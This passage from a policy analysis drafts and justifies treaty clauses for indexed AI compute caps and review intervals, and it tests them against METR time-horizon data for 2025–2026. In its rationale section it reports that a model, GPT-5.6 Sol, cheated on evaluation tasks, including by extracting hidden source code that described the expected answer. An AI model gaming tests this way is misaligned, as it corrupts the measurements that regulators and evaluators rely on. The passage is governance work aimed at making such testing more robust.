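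The drafter can solve this by indexing the cap so that it halves every 3.6 months without a vote. Drift then comes only from error in the forecast. The indexed cap becomes four times too lax after 10.1 months if efficiency doubles every 2.1 months, and four times too strict after 10.3 months if efficiency doubles every 12. Subtracting the three-month lag leaves 7.1 and 7.3 months, so a six-month interval is short enough at both ends of the range.

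The review clause doesn't work if the doubling time is far outside the range. If AI researchers brought the doubling time down to 1.3 months, as Cotra's argument suggests they might, the indexed cap would exceed its tolerance after about four months. The treaty therefore also needs a procedure for acting between sessions.

The reporting threshold should not be indexed. If it rose by formula, developers of increasingly capable models would be exempt from reporting without anyone deciding that this was safe. A cap that tightens automatically is less risky.

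### Model wording

In this wording, the Office is the treaty's technical body, the Director heads it, and the Council is the political body that votes on thresholds.

1. Every month, the Office shall measure (a) the training compute that lawful models need to reach fixed test scores and (b) the longest time horizon of any model, released or unreleased. It shall publish both series, their doubling times and error ranges, and its rule for scoring attempts that break a task's rules. When it changes its tests, it shall retest earlier models and recalculate the series.
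2. Until the Office has twelve months of its own data, it shall use a doubling time of 3.6 months for (a) and METR's November 2026 edition for (b).
3. Developers shall give the Office access to their models. They may correct factual errors and protect trade secrets, but may not withhold or delay any figure that paragraph 1 requires.
4. The cap shall halve once in each doubling time of (a), at the rate the Council last adopted. The reporting threshold shall change only by decision of the Council.
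5. The Council shall reset both thresholds at regular sessions. The number of months between the measurement dates for two sessions shall be 3.3 times the shorter of the two doubling times, minus 3, but at least three and at most six. New thresholds shall bind three months after the measurement date.
6. If a monthly measurement puts the cap's drift above 3, the Director may lower the cap at once for up to 90 days and shall call an early session.
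7. Series (b) counts as missing if the top of the 95% range for the leading model is more than eight times the bottom. The next interval shall then be three months. Until the Office has better tests, the Council shall use the Epoch Capabilities Index and count 4.2 points as one doubling.
8. If parties dispute a measurement, three experts whom the Council has appointed in advance shall settle it within two weeks. Until then, the stricter threshold applies.
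9. The Council shall decide by a two-thirds vote. If it reaches no decision, the reporting threshold stays in force, the cap keeps falling at the last agreed rate for up to twelve months from the last agreed measurement date, and the Council meets again within three months.
10. A conference of all parties shall review the rest of the treaty every three years.

### The reasons for the wording

Paragraph 3 gives the Office rights that independent testers lack today. For its October 2026 assessment, METR agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That year, OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers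 who rely on voluntary access may have to accept such terms, but under a treaty those terms would let a company edit or delay the number that determines its own limit.

The scoring rule in paragraph 1 addresses a problem METR had when it tested the same model. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Rival governments would each prefer the treatment that suited them, so the Office has to publish its rule before it tests the model.

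Other choices in the analysis matter less but could still cause disputes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers the horizons by 10% to 15%. Naming an edition in the treaty settles such choices in advance, and retesting earlier models prevents a change of tests from being mistaken for growth in capability.

Paragraph 5 uses the formula for the reporting duty, where 3.3 is log₂ 10. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula gives an interval of nine months, so the six-month maximum applies. The interval drops below six months only when the doubling time is under 2.7 months, and it reaches the three-month minimum at 1.8 months.

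The Director's emergency power takes effect at a drift of 3 because measurements are imprecise. With an error of 0.7 doublings, a reading of 3 could mean a true drift from 1.8 to 4.9, and waiting for a reading of 4 would often be too late. The power lasts 90 days because an ordinary change takes three months. Unless the council approved them, the 30-day powers in the two later treaty drafts would lapse two months before an ordinary change could replace them.

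Paragraph 7 defines saturation by the width of the error range, which is easier to check than whether a test still seems hard. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* spans a factor of more than 12, so that measurement would have counted as missing. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a reasonable substitute because it depends less on any single test. But the figure of 4.2 points per doubling is approximate, and the parties shouldn't rely on it for long.

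Some disputes will be about what the treaty should measure. A government that wants fewer reviews could cite Naam's comparison of METR's trend with real work inside AI companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the real-work horizons at an 80% success rate are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's objection deserves an answer, but the three experts in paragraph 8 cannot give one in two weeks. The parties should choose the kind of task they care about before they sign, and reopen that choice only at the three-year conference.

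Paragraph 9 matters most if states cannot agree. Under a fixed cap, any group of states large enough to block a decision could keep an outdated limit in place. An indexed cap keeps tightening, which gives those states a reason to negotiate. The twelve-month stop protects states that want a looser cap. If efficiency were doubling only once a year, the cap would be five times too strict after twelve months, and without the stop, states that preferred a strict cap could keep blocking every correction.

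### Testing the intervals on 2025 and 2026

No published, dated series of algorithmic efficiency is good enough to test the cap directly, so the best substitute is METR's time horizons. In this test, the parties hypothetically set a fixed threshold on 1 March 2025, when the record time horizon was about one hour. Under the cap's tolerance of k = 4, the threshold is out of tolerance once the record passes four hours.

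| Model | Released | Time horizon | Growth since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 3.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 6.6 |
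| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 16 |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Up to 27 |

All the estimates except the last come from version 1.1 of METR's series. The last comes from the longer and harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

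Gemini 3 Pro came within three minutes of the four-hour limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in late November 2025, almost nine months after the start. The next table shows what reviews on each schedule would have found. The last column gives the total time out of tolerance up to 20 November 2026, assuming each new threshold took three months to become binding.

| Review interval | Sessions | Drift found | Time already out of tolerance at the session | Total by November 2026 |
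|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | September 2025, March 2026, September 2026 | 3.6, 3.4, at least 1.3 | None | About 2 months |
| 12 months | March 2026 | 12 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | March 2028 | Up to 27 so far | 27 months | 12 months |
| 60 months | March 2030 | Up to 27 so far | 51 months | 12 months |

Sessions every six months would have been just frequent enough to keep up with the drift, but the lag would still have caused two lapses. The threshold based on March 2025 data would have stayed in force until December, about a week after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Its replacement, based on GPT-5, would have allowed horizons of up to 14 hours 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview passed that limit in April 2026, and the next threshold would not have taken effect until June.

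The yearly review in Miotti and Wasil's draft would have left the threshold out of tolerance for six months. Under the three-year interval in the two later drafts, the parties would not yet have held their first session. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will have grown about 500-fold by March 2028. If the doubling time returns to seven months, they will have grown about 120-fold. By the end of a five-year interval, they would have grown 1,300-fold in the slow case and more than 50,000-fold in the fast one, though an extrapolation that long is not very reliable.

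The data errors considered here would not change the results for the longer intervals. Even if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its range, the yearly review would have found the tolerance exceeded. Faisal notes that most of the human completion times in the November tasks are estimates, but even the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would leave the 27 hours at almost 12. Starting at one hour also avoids the distortion that Fithian found below 30 minutes.

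The result for six-monthly reviews is much less certain. With the same range for Claude Opus 4.6, the drift in March 2026 could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 18.5. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original test had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. The entire fourfold tolerance lies in that one-to-four-hour range.

The parties would also have seen different numbers at the time. In September 2025, METR was still using version 1.0, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59 minutes and GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes. From those figures, the parties would have calculated a drift of 2.3, whereas version 1.1 gives 3.6 for the same two models. A session on 1 March 2026 would have relied on figures that METR corrected two days later. A correction of up to 20% could be the difference between a drift of 3.4 and one just over 4.

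### Testing the model clause

The model clause would have done better than a fixed threshold. This test assumes that the parties reviewed an indexed limit every six months, using the doubling time known at each review. That was 7 months in March 2025, about 4.4 months in September (from ryan_greenblatt's estimate of 135 days), and 4 months in March 2026 (from the trend for 2024 and 2025). Drift would have peaked at about 2.2 in November 2025. By November 2026 it would have been 0.5, which means the limit had moved twice as far as capability. Both values are well within the tolerance of 4, and the limit would never have lapsed while the parties waited for a new one to take effect.

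The six-month maximum would have mattered more than the formula for setting the next review date. In March 2025, with a doubling time of 7 months, the formula alone would have scheduled the first review for November 2026. By then, horizons had grown up to 27-fold.

The test also exposes a weakness. From March 2026, paragraph 7 would have required sessions every three months because METR's estimates had become too imprecise. METR did not publish results from longer tasks until November, so the sessions in June and September would have depended on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To avoid this, the Office should start building harder tests well before the old ones become too imprecise, perhaps when the leading model completes half of the longest tasks.

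### Signs that the interval is wrong

Once the treaty is in force, the parties can use its review record to check whether the interval is right. If they repeatedly find the tolerance exceeded, they are meeting too rarely or taking too long to act. One such finding may be bad luck, but if the interval is meant to fail once in five reviews, two failures in a row should happen by chance only once in 25 pairs, assuming they are independent. The parties can calculate from the drift how far to shorten the interval. Suppose a fixed threshold has drifted eightfold when the data behind it are nine months old. That is three doublings, so D is 3 months. With k = 4, the data can be at most six months old, so a three-month lag leaves an interval of three months. Cutting the lag to one month would allow an interval of five. For an indexed cap, the parties should first make the cap fall faster.

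If emergency changes outnumber scheduled ones, the Director is probably doing the Council's work. If the emergency changes come at fairly regular intervals, ordinary growth is too fast for the schedule, and the parties should update the halving rate and meet more often. If each follows the release of one surprisingly capable model, extra sessions will not help much, but a lower cap with a safety margin for such jumps would reduce the need for emergency action.

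The Council will sometimes meet when the Office has nothing new to report. If the Office is short of staff or computing power, the parties should pay for more. Money may not remove every delay, since METR's staff, for example, have to repair broken tasks and check suspicious attempts by hand. If the measurements can't be made faster, the parties should lengthen the review interval to match them and let the indexing rule adjust the cap between reviews.

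Postponed dates may mean that sessions cost more than the parties assumed. Anthropic doubled its interval after missing one testing deadline, but the square-root rule justifies doubling only if a session costs four times as much as expected. A delay of a few days calls for more staff or a shorter agenda. A government that prefers the old threshold may also keep asking for delays when the measurements are ready. In that case, the Office should still publish on the due date, and the treaty should count a postponed session as one that reached no decision. The cap then keeps falling under paragraph 9, so the government gains nothing by delaying.
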